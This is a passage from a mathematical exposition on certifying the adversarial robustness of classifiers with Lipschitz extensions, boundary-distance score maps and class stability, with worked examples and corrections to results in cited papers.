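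The obvious extension can have a larger Lipschitz constant than the one the theorem guarantees. Writing an input as (u, v), the linear scores (1 − u/4 − v/3, u/4, v/3) take the correct one-hot values at A, B and C. But their Lipschitz constant is about 0.520, compared with √2/3 ≈ 0.471 for the theorem's extension, so they certify a radius of only 1.36. Explicit formulas for Kirszbraun extensions exist, but they are more complicated than those of McShane and Whitney.

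Alternatively, we can apply the McShane–Whitney formulas to each coordinate separately. The score for A is 1 at A and 0 at B and C, so its constant is 1/3, from the distance to C. The constants for B and C are 1/4 and 1/3. The bound with one constant per score gives B a radius of

1 / (1/4 + 1/3) = 12/7, or about 1.71.

Combining the separate constants into a single ℓ2 constant for the vector reduces the radius to 1.33, because the best constant we can then guarantee is √(1/9 + 1/16 + 1/9), about 0.534. This loss can grow with the number of labels, since K scores with constant 1/(2r) each give a combined bound of √K/(2r), whereas Kirszbraun's map has a constant of at most √2/(2r).

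Kontorovich and Weiss avoid the one-hot codes altogether. Their score for label y is minus the distance from x to the nearest example with that label:

F_y(x) = −d(x, S_y),

where S_y is the set of examples labelled y. The largest score belongs to the nearest example, so decoding gives the nearest-neighbour label for any number of classes. Moving x by some distance changes its distance to any set by at most as much, so each score has a constant of at most 1. The label therefore holds within half the lead of the top score. Kontorovich and Weiss define the margin with this factor of one half already in it, so their margin is itself a certified radius. At B the scores are (−4, 0, −5), the lead is 4, and the radius is 2.

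| Radius certified at | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot codes, one global constant | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| One-hot codes, one constant per score | 1.5 | 1.71 | 1.5 |
| Distance scores | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

The methods agree at A and C, which are the closest pair, and differ at B. With a global constant, B's radius is based on the distance between A and C, although both are farther than that from B. With one constant per score, B's own score can be less steep because B is farther from its neighbours. The score for A is still steep because it has to fall to 0 at C, and the bound assumes that it could rise equally fast from B to A. The distance scores don't have to reach fixed values, and they use the distance of 4 between A and B directly. The resulting radius is exact for the nearest-neighbour classifier, because the point (2, 0) is equally far from A and B.

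### Why Kirszbraun's theorem fails for pixel-wise disturbances

A limit on how much each pixel may change is a limit on the ℓ∞ length of the disturbance, and Kirszbraun's theorem does not cover ℓ∞ distance between inputs. Three inputs in the plane are enough to show what goes wrong:

(1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, 1).

In ℓ∞, each pair of the three inputs is 2 apart. Mapping the inputs to the corners of an equilateral triangle with side length 2 in the Euclidean plane preserves these distances, so the map's Lipschitz constant on these inputs is 1.

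The origin is at an ℓ∞ distance of 1 from each input, so an extension of the map with constant 1 would have to send it to a point within 1 of all three corners. No such point exists, because even the centre of the triangle, the point closest to all three, is 2/√3 (about 1.155) from each. Any extension to the origin therefore has a constant of at least 2/√3.

One-hot codes have this problem when we measure scores in ℓ2, because three one-hot codes form an equilateral triangle with sides of length √2. More labels make it worse. The corners of a cube with sides of length 2 are all 2 apart in ℓ∞ and all 1 from the centre. In a space with enough dimensions, we can put an example of each of K labels at a different corner. On the examples the constant is √2/2, but the score vector at the centre must be at least √((K − 1)/K) from some code. The constant therefore has to grow by a factor of at least

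√(2(K − 1)/K).

This is 1 for two labels, 1.155 for three and 1.34 for ten, and it approaches √2 as the number of labels grows. For ten labels, the margin bound certifies at most 0.745 at the examples, although half the separation is 1. An image with hundreds of pixels has more than enough dimensions for this arrangement. But this is a worst case that requires all the examples to be equally far from one input, and real data need not be arranged that way.

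The loss disappears if we also measure the scores in ℓ∞. One-hot codes are then 1 apart, so the constant on the examples is 1/(2r). The McShane–Whitney formulas extend each coordinate with a constant of at most 1/(2r). Since the ℓ∞ distance between two score vectors is the largest difference in any coordinate, the whole map has that constant too. In the three-point example, the origin can have the scores (½, ½, ½), which are ½ from each code in ℓ∞, as far as the constant allows. In ℓ2 the same vector is 0.866 from each code, but the constant on the examples allows only 0.707. The margin bound for ℓ∞ scores has a factor of 2 instead of √2, so the certified radius is 1/(2 · 1/(2r)) = r, half the separation.

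### Target spaces that never raise the constant

The same reasoning shows which spaces of scores allow extension without loss from every input space. To extend a map f to a new input x, we need a score that lies in the ball of radius L · d(x, xᵢ) around f(xᵢ) for every example xᵢ. The triangle inequality ensures that the radii of any two of these balls add up to at least the distance between their centres. But three discs in the Euclidean plane can touch in pairs without all sharing a point, as the discs of radius 1 around the corners of the triangle do.

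Naor and Sheffield (2010), in *Absolutely minimal Lipschitz extension of tree-valued mappings*, recall that a target space allows extension without loss from every metric space if and only if it meets two conditions. First, any two of its points must have a point between them at every fraction of the distance. Second, any collection of balls in which every two intersect must have a common point. The real line, ℓ∞ spaces and metric trees meet both conditions. A metric tree is a set of line segments joined at their ends without loops, with distance measured along the segments.

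For classification, the natural tree is a star with one arm for each label. A point on arm y at distance t from the hub represents label y with confidence t. Two points on the same arm are |t − t′| apart, and points on different arms are t + t′ apart, because the path between them runs through the hub. The label can't change until the score reaches the hub, so the certified radius is t/L. If all the codes are at distance 1 from the hub, codes for different labels are 2 apart, L is 1/r, and each example gets the radius r for any input norm. In the ℓ∞ example above, the origin maps to the hub.

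Kontorovich and Weiss use this star in a proof about how many examples a learner needs. They cite McShane and Whitney for the extension, but those formulas cover only real-valued functions. The result on trees provides the extension they need.

We can also use the arms to choose how to divide the room between examples. For A, B and C, put the codes at distances 1.5, 2.5 and 1.5 from the hub. The codes for A and C are then 3 apart, and the code for B is 4 from each of them. None of these distances exceeds the distance between the corresponding inputs, so L is at most 1 and an extension with constant 1 exists. It certifies a radius of 2.5 at B and still certifies 1.5 at A and C. Distance scores give the same radii if we add 1 to the score for B. The nearest-neighbour boundary between A and B runs halfway between them, but C is closer to A and limits its radius. Moving the boundary towards A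 therefore gives B a larger radius without reducing the radius at A or C.

Extensions with the same constant are usually not unique, and Naor and Sheffield look for the best one. They call an extension absolutely minimal if no change to it on an open region away from the examples can lower the Lipschitz constant on that region. This property matters for certificates that use local slopes. They prove that a map into a metric tree has exactly one absolutely minimal extension, under mild conditions on the input space that ordinary d-dimensional space satisfies. A map into an ℓ∞ space can have many. If 0 goes to (0, 0) and 1 goes to (1, 0), the first coordinate has to rise steadily between them, but the second can follow any path from 0 back to 0 with slope at most 1.

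### Classifiers built from these extensions

Averaging U and V reproduces the nearest-neighbour classifier, including its sensitivity to wrong labels. To reduce this sensitivity, *Integrating Lipschitz Extensions and Probabilistic Modelling for Metric Space Classification* (2026) smooths the labels before extending them. With labels 0 and 1, it replaces each example's label with a weighted average of all the labels, in which an example at distance t has a weight such as e^(−λt). It then extends these averages, and the classifier returns 1 where the score is above 0.5.

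Smoothing with exponential weights gives the labels a Lipschitz constant of at most λ/2, however close two differently labelled examples are. The logarithm of each class's total weight changes by at most λ per unit of distance, so the difference between the two logarithms changes by at most 2λ. The smoothed label is the logistic function of that difference, and the logistic function has a slope of at most 1/4. A smaller λ lowers this bound, but if λ is too small, all the smoothed labels approach the overall share of examples with label 1, and the classifier can no longer distinguish the classes.

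In the five-point case with the wrong label at −2, smoothing with λ = 1 changes that label to about 0.28, so the classifier no longer assigns the example the wrong class. The Lipschitz constant on the examples falls from 10 to about 0.26, and the radius certified at −1.9 rises from 0.05 to about 0.89. Dropping the mislabeled example gives a larger radius, 1.95, but requires someone to decide which examples to drop.

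The paper tests the average of U and V and also an extension due to Milman and Oberman, which chooses the value at each input that minimises the steepest slope to any example. Without smoothing, this extension gives nearest-neighbour labels too. The tests used 30 random splits of four datasets and compared both extensions, after smoothing, with standard classifiers:

- On rice varieties, the Milman–Oberman version and a support vector machine had the highest median accuracy.
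- On breast cancer data, most methods exceeded 95%, with the support vector machine slightly ahead.
- On wine quality, random forests and the support vector machine were the most accurate. The Milman–Oberman version ranked wines well, with a median area under the ROC curve of nearly 0.85, compared with less than 0.75 for the support vector machine.
- On spam, random forests and the support vector machine were slightly better on all measures.

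These results show that the method is a reasonable classifier for small tables of data. They don't include certified radii, although the constant is known and the radii would take almost no computation.

Prototype classifiers have been evaluated for robustness. They keep the nearest-neighbour rule but replace the examples with a smaller set of learned points, called prototypes. Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann (2020), in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*, certify a radius of

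½ (distance to the nearest prototype with another label − distance to the nearest prototype).

This is the distance-score bound with prototypes in place of examples. It holds for any seminorm, which is like a norm but can give some non-zero vectors length zero, so the classifier can ignore irrelevant features. The bound is exact for some inputs and poor for others. With prototypes at (0, 0) and (4, 0) and Euclidean distance, the certified radius at (0, 10) is only 0.385, although the boundary is 2 away.

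The certificate holds in the norm the classifier uses. A radius R in ℓ2 is also valid in ℓ1, but in ℓ∞ it guarantees only R divided by the square root of the number of pixels, or R/28 for a 28-by-28 image. Saralajew and colleagues therefore trained separate models for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 on the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. The table gives the certified accuracy of their best prototype model and of the best neural network in their comparison.

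| Data and distance | Prototypes, accuracy | Prototypes, certified | Best network, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ℓ∞ distance 0.3 | 96.3% | 79.4% | 92.0% |
| Photographs, ℓ∞ distance 8/255 | 40.7% | 20.4% | 32.0% |
| Digits, ℓ2 distance 1.58 | 97.1% | 44.7% | 69.0% |
| Photographs, ℓ2 distance 36/255 | 59.5% | 44.0% | about 73% |

The prototype models performed clearly worse, and on photographs even their ordinary accuracy was low. Their advantage was speed, since computing the certificate after classification takes only a subtraction and a halving. Certifying a network by random sampling took 15 seconds for a single photograph, and a prototype model certified the entire test set in that time.

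How the prototypes are trained matters as much as the rule. The models in the table were trained to increase the difference between the two distances, which the certificate depends on. A probabilistic variant trained only to predict the right label was more accurate on undisturbed digits, at 98.3%, but an attack within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.3 fooled it on every test image.

Low accuracy on photographs suggests that distances between images measured in raw pixels are a poor guide to what the images show. In *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training*, Khalid and Paaßen (2026) pass the image through a neural network and compare its output with prototypes. If the network has Lipschitz constant L and the prototype classifier is robust within radius ε at the network's output, the combined classifier is robust within radius ε/L at the image.

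To keep L near 1, they add random noise to each training image and penalise the network if the output moves further than the image did. The combined model reached about 98% accuracy on MNIST and about 70% on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a small set of photographs. Under an attack that takes a single step along the gradient, it lost accuracy more slowly than the same network with only the penalty, only the prototypes or neither. It failed on the digits only once they were so distorted that a person might not recognise them, but its answers on the photographs still changed after alterations that would not mislead a person.

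None of this certifies the labels' robustness, because the penalty measures the slope only between training images and randomly disturbed copies of them. Random noise can miss the harmful directions, as it did with Szegedy and colleagues' digit network. The theorem requires an upper bound on L that holds in every direction, which Khalid and Paaßen do not compute.

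## Extending a classifier that already labels every input

An extension from examples must label all the inputs between them. A trained classifier already labels those inputs, so its decision boundary is fixed and we can choose only the scores. We want scores that reproduce the classifier's labels and change slowly. The distance to the decision boundary gives such scores for any classifier with at least two labels, even if no gap separates the classes.

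### The distance score map

Let f be a classification function on a domain X. Its boundary distance at x is

h(x) = the greatest lower bound of ‖x − z‖ over all inputs z in X with f(z) ≠ f(x).

The boundary distance h(x) has to be a greatest lower bound because there may be no nearest input with another label. For the step function, h(0.5) is 0.5, although the input 0 has label +1 and only negative inputs have label −1. Any certifier that returned more than h(x) would be unsound, so, as Brau and colleagues note, h(x) is the largest possible certificate.

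The value of h depends only on which inputs share a label, so changing the labels 0 and 1 to 0 and 1000 does not change h. This avoids one of Liu and Hansen's objections to the Lipschitz constant.

The distance score map multiplies the boundary distance by the one-hot code of the label:

H(x) = h(x) · e_y, where y = f(x).

Suppose a classifier on the line gives label 1 to inputs below 0, label 2 to inputs from 0 up to but not including 1, and label 3 to inputs from 1 onwards. Then H(−0.7) is (0.7, 0, 0), H(0.4) is (0, 0.4, 0) and H(1.5) is (0, 0, 0.5). The score for label 2 rises from 0 at the input 0 to 0.5 at the input 0.5, then falls back to 0 at the input 1.

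Wherever h(x) is positive, exactly one coordinate of H(x) is positive, and largest-coordinate decoding returns f(x). On the decision boundary all the scores are 0, so the decoding rule must break a tie and may return the wrong label. In this example, f gives the input 1 label 3, but a rule that picks the first tied label returns label 1. This loses no certificate, because an input on the boundary has no positive radius.

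With two labels, one score is enough: the signed distance, which is h(x) where the label is +1 and −h(x) where it is −1. Boczko and Young (2018), in *The Signed Distance Function*, proposed that learning algorithms should fit this function instead of the values −1 and +1, because it contains more geometric information. They estimated it at each example from the distance to the nearest example of the other class, then fitted a function to the estimates. On problems in the plane with a straight boundary, their classifier was right about 98% of the time, compared with about 96% for the best support vector machine. On a four-by-four checkerboard, the figures were 96.3% and 94.5%. These classifiers have no certificates, because a function fitted to estimated distances can be steeper than the true distance.

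### Why the Lipschitz constant is 1

Suppose X is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Then for all x and y in X, the distance between H(x) and H(y) is at most ‖x − y‖.

Start with two inputs that have the same label. H(x) and H(y) then lie on the same axis, |h(x) − h(y)| apart. Any input z whose label differs from that of y also differs from that of x, so

h(x) ≤ ‖x − z‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ + ‖y − z‖.

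We can choose z so that ‖y − z‖ is as close as we like to h(y). Hence h(x) ≤ ‖x − y‖ + h(y). Exchanging x and y in this argument proves the other half of the claim.

If x and y have different labels, H(x) − H(y) has the entries h(x) and −h(y) and is zero elsewhere. Its ℓ1 norm is h(x) + h(y), and its other ℓp norms are no larger. Because the labels differ, neither h(x) nor h(y) can exceed ‖x − y‖, but this only shows that the Lipschitz constant is at most 2.

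To get 1, move along the straight line from x to y, and let w be the end of the initial stretch with the label of x. At w or just beyond it, there are inputs with another label, so h(x) ≤ ‖x − w‖. At w or just before it, there are inputs with the label of x, which is not the label of y, so h(y) ≤ ‖y − w‖. Because w is on the line,

h(x) + h(y) ≤ ‖x − w‖ + ‖w − y‖ = ‖x − y‖.

The number of times the label changes between w and y does not matter. The proof works for every norm on the inputs, including ℓ∞, where Kirszbraun's theorem fails. In effect, H maps each input x to a point at distance h(x) from the hub of a star with one arm per label.

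Liu and Hansen prove the same result using two points on the line between x and y, one where the label first changes going from x to y and one where it first changes going from y to x. As printed, the last step pairs each input with the farther of these points, so the distances sum to at least ‖x − y‖, but the proof needs a sum of at most ‖x − y‖. Swapping the two points in that step fixes the proof.

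### Scores with fixed values

A more obvious idea is to give every input its one-hot code, except in a thin strip around the boundary, where the scores change from one code to the other. Urysohn's lemma guarantees a continuous function that equals 0 on one closed set and 1 on another, as long as the sets have no point in common, but it doesn't limit the function's slope.

Liu and Hansen compare the two constructions on the interval from 0 to 2, where the label changes at 1. If the strip extends ε to either side of 1, the scores must change from (1, 0) to (0, 1) over a distance of 2ε. The Lipschitz constant in ℓ2 is therefore at least √2/(2ε), which is about 7.1 for ε = 0.1 and 71 for ε = 0.01. The constant of H is 1 however close we come to the boundary.

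Both maps decode to the same labels outside the strip, but fixed codes give every input there the same radius, which is at most ε. Fixed codes have the same drawback when there is a gap between the classes. H's scores avoid it because they vary with the distance the certificate is meant to measure.

### Domains that are not convex

The proof for differently labelled inputs needs the straight line between them to lie in the domain. Von Berg and colleagues state that the signed distance has Lipschitz constant 1 on any path-connected domain, meaning one where a path, possibly curved, joins any two points. But their proof also uses the straight line between the inputs, which can leave such a domain.

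A squared-off letter C gives a counterexample. It consists of the horizontal segments from (0, 0.1) to (1, 0.1) and from (0, −0.1) to (1, −0.1), with a vertical segment joining their left ends. Points whose second coordinate is at least 0 have label +1, and the rest have label −1. The two tips at the right are 0.2 apart, and each is the other's nearest point with the opposite label. Their signed distances are 0.2 and −0.2, which differ by 0.4, so the constant is at least 2. It is exactly 2, because the proof of the upper bound of 2 did not use the straight line between points and so still applies.

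The unsigned distance h has Lipschitz constant 1 on every domain. When the labels of x and y differ, neither h(x) nor h(y) exceeds ‖x − y‖, so |h(x) − h(y)| doesn't either. The error in the signed case should change only numerical factors in the bounds that von Berg and colleagues derive from it.

Dividing the signed distance by the correct constant of 2 gives each tip a radius of 0.1. Within the C, every point less than 0.2 from a tip has that tip's label. But if the gap is later labeled, the point (1, 0) halfway between the tips can match the label of at most one tip, so the tips cannot both have a radius above 0.1.

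Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, start with labels on a set where each class is closed and define scores on the whole space. The boundary consists of the points that are equally far from their two nearest classes. At every other point, the score of the nearest class is the distance to that boundary, and the other classes score zero. The whole space contains the straight line between any two points, so this map always has Lipschitz constant 1.

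On the line with the interval from −0.1 to 0.1 removed, h(0.9) is 1, the distance to the other piece. The signed distance has Lipschitz constant 2 on this domain, so it certifies a radius of only 0.5. The map of Béthune and colleagues puts the boundary at 0 and certifies 0.9. For a finite set of examples, the same map gives the exact distance to the nearest-neighbour boundary. With prototypes at (0, 0) and (4, 0), it certifies a radius of 2 at the point (0, 10), where half the difference between its distances to the two prototypes gave 0.385.

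Images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1 form a cube, which is convex, so a classifier that labels the whole cube needs none of these repairs. Liu and Hansen's extra label for outside points also removes the problem. But the lines of the C have no thickness, so the extra label would make the boundary distance zero everywhere on it.

### A radius equal to the boundary distance

The margin of H at x is h(x), because every score except the highest is zero. With L = 1, the general margin bound gives a radius of h(x)/√2 in ℓ2 and h(x)/2 in ℓ∞. Both radii understate the true distance to the boundary, even though the map and its constant are the best available, because the bound allows for another score to rise while the highest score falls. Under H, the other scores stay at zero until the input crosses the boundary.

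Using a separate Lipschitz constant for each pair of labels removes the loss. Leino shows that each difference Hᵢ − Hⱼ has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The difference changes by at most |h(x) − h(y)| between inputs with the same label and by at most h(x) + h(y) between inputs with different labels. Neither quantity exceeds ‖x − y‖, as shown in the proof for H. The highest score at x exceeds every other score by h(x), so the certified radius is h(x), which is exact. For the step function at 0.5, this gives 0.5 instead of about 0.354. Measuring the scores in ℓ1 while keeping the input norm has the same effect, because the factor in the margin bound is then 1.

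In ℓ2, an attacker can use the signed distance to find both the direction and the distance to the nearest boundary point. Where the gradient exists, it has length 1 and lies along the line to that point. Béthune and colleagues point out that a single step of length h(x) in the right direction therefore reaches the boundary, whereas attacks on ordinary networks usually take many steps. The certificate remains correct, since no shorter disturbance can change the label.

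### Completeness and its limit for piecewise-linear networks

Complete verification must recognise every robust input of any network it is given. Leino defines a weaker completeness that lets whoever trains the network choose the scores. A certification method is complete in this sense on a family of score maps if, for every labelling the family can produce, the method certifies all the robust inputs of at least one map in the family that produces those labels.

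Leino proves that Lipschitz certification is complete in this sense on the family of all Lipschitz score maps. For any map in the family, the distance score map of its labels certifies x at distance ε exactly when h(x) ≥ ε, that is, when every input closer than ε has the same label as x. The same distance score map works for every ε and every input and keeps all the labels, which the earlier theorem of Leino, Wang and Fredrikson did not guarantee.

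Most networks in this field cannot produce the scores that the theorem needs. Networks built from max(0, t) or from MinMax, which sorts pairs of numbers, are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space splits into finitely many flat-sided regions with linear scores on each. In these networks, the inputs that are only just certified at ε have a lead equal to a fixed number and form flat pieces. But the inputs at Euclidean distance ε from a corner of the decision boundary form a curve. Leino concludes that Lipschitz certification is not complete on piecewise-linear networks when distances are Euclidean.

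His example has inputs (u, v), with one label where both coordinates are negative and another everywhere else. The boundary is where max(u, v) = 0, and it has a right-angled corner at the origin. The score max(u, v) has Lipschitz constant 1 and gives the correct labels. If u and v are both positive, the nearest boundary point is the origin, at distance √(u² + v²), but the score certifies a radius equal to only the larger coordinate. At (0.4, 0.4), it certifies a radius of 0.4, while the true distance is about 0.566.

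At ε = 0.5, the score fails to certify inputs in a square with sides of length 0.5 next to the corner. Only the inputs in a quarter disc of radius 0.5, which fills 79% of the square, are non-robust. At a corner where d perpendicular faces meet, the non-robust share equals the share of a d-dimensional cube that its inscribed ball fills, which is 52% in three dimensions and 0.25% in ten. So in ten dimensions, almost every uncertified input in the cube is robust. The farthest is √10 · ε from the boundary, more than three times the required distance.

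Extra linear pieces can round off the scores. Replacing max(u, v) with the largest of u, v and (u + v)/√2 leaves the labels and the Lipschitz constant unchanged. The new score certifies the exact distance at (0.4, 0.4) and at least 92% of the true distance everywhere else. One extra piece is enough for this accuracy in the plane, but in high dimensions the number of directions needed for a fixed accuracy grows exponentially with the number of faces that meet at the corner.

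Leino also trained networks on points that lay at least 0.5 from this boundary, with one class curving around the corner. Two neurons are enough to represent the boundary. A trained network with 20 neurons certified more of the points than the two-neuron solution, but certifying nearly all of them took 200 neurons. The smaller networks tended to learn a blunter corner, so in practice the limit may reduce accuracy as well as the number of certified points. Leino expects networks to do worse on new data, because training rewards a network for rounding its scores only where a corner comes close to a training example.

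Leino proves that certification with exact local constants is also incomplete on piecewise-linear networks, so using local slopes does not help. Changing the norm to ℓ1 or ℓ∞ does help, because distances to a piecewise-linear boundary are then piecewise linear, and so is H. In ℓ∞, for example, the distance from (u, v) to the corner boundary is max(u, v) when both coordinates are positive, so the simple score is already exact. For ℓ2, Leino recommends activation functions that can produce curved scores.

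### The cost of computing the distance

Completeness guarantees that good scores exist, but not that they are easy to find. If we could compute h(x) for a given network built from max(0, t), we could compare it with ε to decide whether the network is robust at x. This decision problem, exact verification, is NP-complete. Conversely, with a complete verifier we can approximate h(x) by bisection, using 20 calls to narrow an interval of length 1 containing h(x) to about a millionth. Computing H for an existing network is therefore about as hard as the exact verification we hoped to avoid.

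The distance is easy to compute when the boundary has a simple explicit description. Béthune and colleagues used the outline of a Koch snowflake, a jagged curve made of many short line segments. They computed its signed distance on a 400 by 400 grid and trained a network with Lipschitz constant 1 to reproduce it. The experiment shows that a classifier with a small constant can have a very irregular boundary. It doesn't give a way to compute the distances for an image classifier, because nobody can list that boundary segment by segment.

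### Networks that approximate the distance scores

Liu and Hansen use H to prove an interpolation theorem. If the inputs lie in a closed and bounded set, then for any ε > 0 some neural network correctly labels every input whose boundary distance is greater than ε. One hidden layer is enough if it can be as wide as necessary. A deep network can instead have a fixed width of d + q + 2, where d is the number of input coordinates and q is the number of labels. For 28-by-28 images and ten labels, this width is 796.

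Because H is continuous, the proof can use a universal approximation theorem to obtain a network whose scores differ from those of H by less than ε/2 throughout the set. If h(x) > ε, H gives the correct label a score above ε and every other label a score of 0. The network's score for the correct label is then above ε/2 and its other scores are below ε/2, so the network labels x correctly.

The network's labels are also robust. Suppose h(x) > ε and the input moves from x by less than h(x) − ε, staying in the set. Its label under f stays the same, and its boundary distance stays above ε because that distance changes no faster than the input moves. The network therefore labels the new input correctly too, so its label at x is robust to a distance of at least h(x) − ε within the set.

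This argument doesn't give the network a small Lipschitz constant, because functions with close values can have very different slopes. For example, x + 0.01 sin(1000x) stays within 0.01 of x, but its slope reaches 11. Liu and Hansen remark that, since H has constant 1, their proof also yields a network that is stable in the Lipschitz sense, but this doesn't follow from closeness in value. A certificate needs an approximation that also preserves the Lipschitz constant. A single score with constant 1 that stays within ε/2 of the signed distance certifies a radius of at least h(x) − ε/2.

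Liu and Hansen add that training usually compares a network's scores with the labels rather than with H, so there is no particular reason to expect it to produce H. They also leave open whether an algorithm can compute the networks in their theorems. They cite cases from other problems where a suitable network provably exists but no algorithm can compute it beyond a certain accuracy.

### Class stability

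To compare whole classifiers, Liu and Hansen add up the boundary distance over the domain M. They call the result class stability:

S(f) = the integral of h(x) over M.

Von Berg and colleagues instead average h under the data distribution, which gives more weight to regions where inputs are common. They also relate this average to certificates by showing that, for any score g with Lipschitz constant L, the average of |g(x)|/L is at most the class stability. The signed distance attains this bound whenever its Lipschitz constant is 1.

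Liu and Hansen illustrate the measure with four functions on the interval from −1 to 1. They report a value of 1 for the step function, 0.5 for the step function with its labels flipped at −0.5 and 0.5, 0 for the function that reverses the labels of all irrational numbers, and 5/4 for a step function that jumps at −0.5 instead of 0.

The value for the flipped labels should be 3/8. Between the inputs 0 and 0.5, the boundary distance rises to 0.25 and returns to 0, which contributes an area of 1/16. It then rises to 0.5 at the right-hand end, which contributes 1/8. The left half is the same, so the total is 2 · (1/16 + 1/8).

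All these figures exclude points outside the interval, although Liu and Hansen's definition gives those points the extra label −1. In that definition the original labels are positive integers, so −1 is a new label, but the examples already use −1 for one class. Read literally, the definition therefore gives that class and the points outside the interval the same label. The table gives the class stability under each reading.

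| Function | Outside ignored | Outside has a new label | Outside shares the label −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step at 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Step at 0, flipped at ±0.5 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 5/16 |
| Rational and irrational numbers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step at −0.5 | 5/4 | 5/8 | 11/16 |

Liu and Hansen use the two plain step functions to argue that a classifier is more stable when its jump is away from most inputs. This holds in the first two columns of values, but the order is reversed in the last column. Class stability can therefore depend on how we treat the edge of the domain, even for functions this simple.

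Their second theorem uses a variant that ignores sets of zero volume. The boundary distance becomes the radius beyond which a ball around x contains a positive volume of inputs with other labels. Two flipped points and the rational numbers both have zero volume, so the first three functions all have a class stability of 1 when the outside is ignored. The variant treats the third function as a reversed step function because almost all numbers are irrational. But every ordinary number a computer stores is rational, and on those inputs the function is the original step function.

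For this variant, Liu and Hansen prove that any measurable classifier on a closed and bounded set has a neural network with three properties:

- Its class stability is at most ε₁ below that of the classifier.
- The inputs where it gives a different label have a total volume below ε₂.
- It gives the correct label at any chosen finite list of inputs with positive boundary distance.

We can choose ε₁ and ε₂ as small as we like. The proof keeps the labels wherever the new boundary distance is at least some small ξ, which lowers the stability by at most ξ times the volume of the domain. It then extends the labels to a continuous function by Tietze's theorem and approximates that function with a network. Tietze's theorem, like Urysohn's lemma, does not bound the slope of the function, so the network may be stable without having scores we could use to certify its stability.

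Exact boundary distances take so much computation that Liu and Hansen estimate class stability with attacks. Any disturbance that changes the label is at least as long as the boundary distance, so an attack gives an upper bound, whereas a certificate gives a lower one. They ran four attacks on four networks trained on handwritten digits. The lowest of the four averages was 13.74 for the VGG16 network and between 3.18 and 4.28 for the other three. VGG16 came first under every attack, but the order of two of the other networks depended on the attack.

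Some of these upper bounds are very loose. An attack that takes a single step along the gradient gave an average bound of 56 for VGG16, about four times the lowest figure. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, no two 28-by-28 images are more than 28 apart in ℓ2, so an average of 56 must come from a different pixel scale or from perturbations that push pixels outside the valid range.

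## When some label changes matter more than others

All the radii so far end at the first change of label, whatever the new label is. But if a classifier grades the severity of a disease from 0 to 4, reading a 4 as a 3 may do little harm, while reading it as a 0 could be fatal. Brau and colleagues' informal definition of robustness allows for such differences by letting the outcome change within a stated tolerance. A Lipschitz map can certify such a tolerance if a serious mistake requires a large change in the score, because a large change in the score requires a large disturbance to the input.

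### Grades on a line

Let the codes be the grades themselves, 0 to 4, and let F be a single score with Lipschitz constant L. The decoding rule rounds F(x) to the nearest whole number, rounds halves up, and replaces anything below 0 or above 4 with the nearer end of the scale. Then a disturbance of length e changes the grade by at most

⌈L · e⌉,

which is L · e rounded up to a whole number.

To prove this, call that whole number n. The disturbed score is at most F(x) + n. Rounding never reverses the order of two scores, and adding n to a score adds exactly n to its rounded value, so the rounded value rises by at most n. The same argument shows that it falls by at most n. Cutting off the scale at 0 and 4 can't move two grades further apart.

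The rule for rounding halves affects how far the grade can move. Python's built-in rounding sends halves to the nearest even number, so raising the score by 1, from 0.5 to 1.5, raises the grade by 2, from 0 to 2.

Suppose L is 2 and the score at x is 2.1, so the grade is 2. A disturbance of length 0.6 moves the score by at most 1.2, and the bound alone allows a change of two grades. But because the score starts at 2.1, the new score lies between 0.9 and 3.3, so the grade can only be 1, 2 or 3. To reach grade 3, the score must rise by 0.4, which takes a disturbance of at least 0.2, and to reach grade 4 it must rise by 1.4, which takes at least 0.7.

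A certified radius shrinks to zero near a decision boundary, but the general bound does not. If L · e is at most 1, no input's label can change by more than one grade. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) seeks the same kind of guarantee for real-valued outputs, which need no rounding: the largest radius within which a prediction stays within a chosen distance of its original value. For a score with Lipschitz constant L, that distance divided by L is one radius that gives this guarantee.

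Codes on a line make sense when the labels have a real order and the steps between them are about equally serious. For scales such as "poor" to "excellent", *Consistent Robust Adversarial Prediction for General Multiclass Classification* (2018) treats the absolute difference between grades as the standard measure of error, a measure that assumes equal steps.

The inputs should also spread out in the same order as the grades. If examples of grades i and j are always at least |i − j| apart, the codes have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 on the examples, and each example keeps its grade within a radius of 0.5. But if examples of all five grades are only 1 apart, the constant rises to 4 because the codes for grades 0 and 4 differ by 4. The radius then drops to 0.125, while distance scores would still certify a radius of 0.5.

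When labels have no order, their numbering is arbitrary again. Changing the codes 0 and 1 to 0 and 1000 didn't affect the radius, because the scale cancelled out, but the relative positions of three codes don't cancel. If cats are 0, dogs are 1 and trucks are 2, a continuous score decoded by rounding has to pass through 1 on the way from a cat to a truck, so some inputs between them get the label "dog". Such a score therefore can't reproduce a classifier whose label jumps straight from 0 to 2.

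### Groups and costs

When labels fall into groups, we can put their codes at the tips of a tree. Suppose the branching points "vehicle" and "animal" are each 2 from the root, and each label's code is 1 beyond its group's branching point. The codes for "car" and "truck" are then 2 apart, and those for "car" and "dog" are 6 apart. If an input's score is at the code for "car", the score has to move 1 before the label can change and 3 before the group can change. A Lipschitz constant of L therefore certifies the label within a radius of 1/L around the input and the group within 3/L.

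Metric trees allow extension from examples without raising L, but the code distances still have to suit the distances between inputs. If examples from the same group are at least 2 apart and examples from different groups are at least 6 apart, L is at most 1, and the certified radii are at least 1 for label changes within a group and 3 for changes between groups. If a dog is only 2 from a car, which belongs to a different group, L rises to 3 and these radii fall to 1/3 and 1. The tree then has no advantage over the star with one arm per label, which would certify a radius of 1 for every label change.

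Mistaking one label for another can be worse than the reverse mistake, so some costs of label changes are not distances. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) uses a matrix that gives the cost of changing each label to each other label, and certifies an example only against changes with a positive cost. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) uses the same kind of matrix for classifiers that vote over noisy copies of the input.

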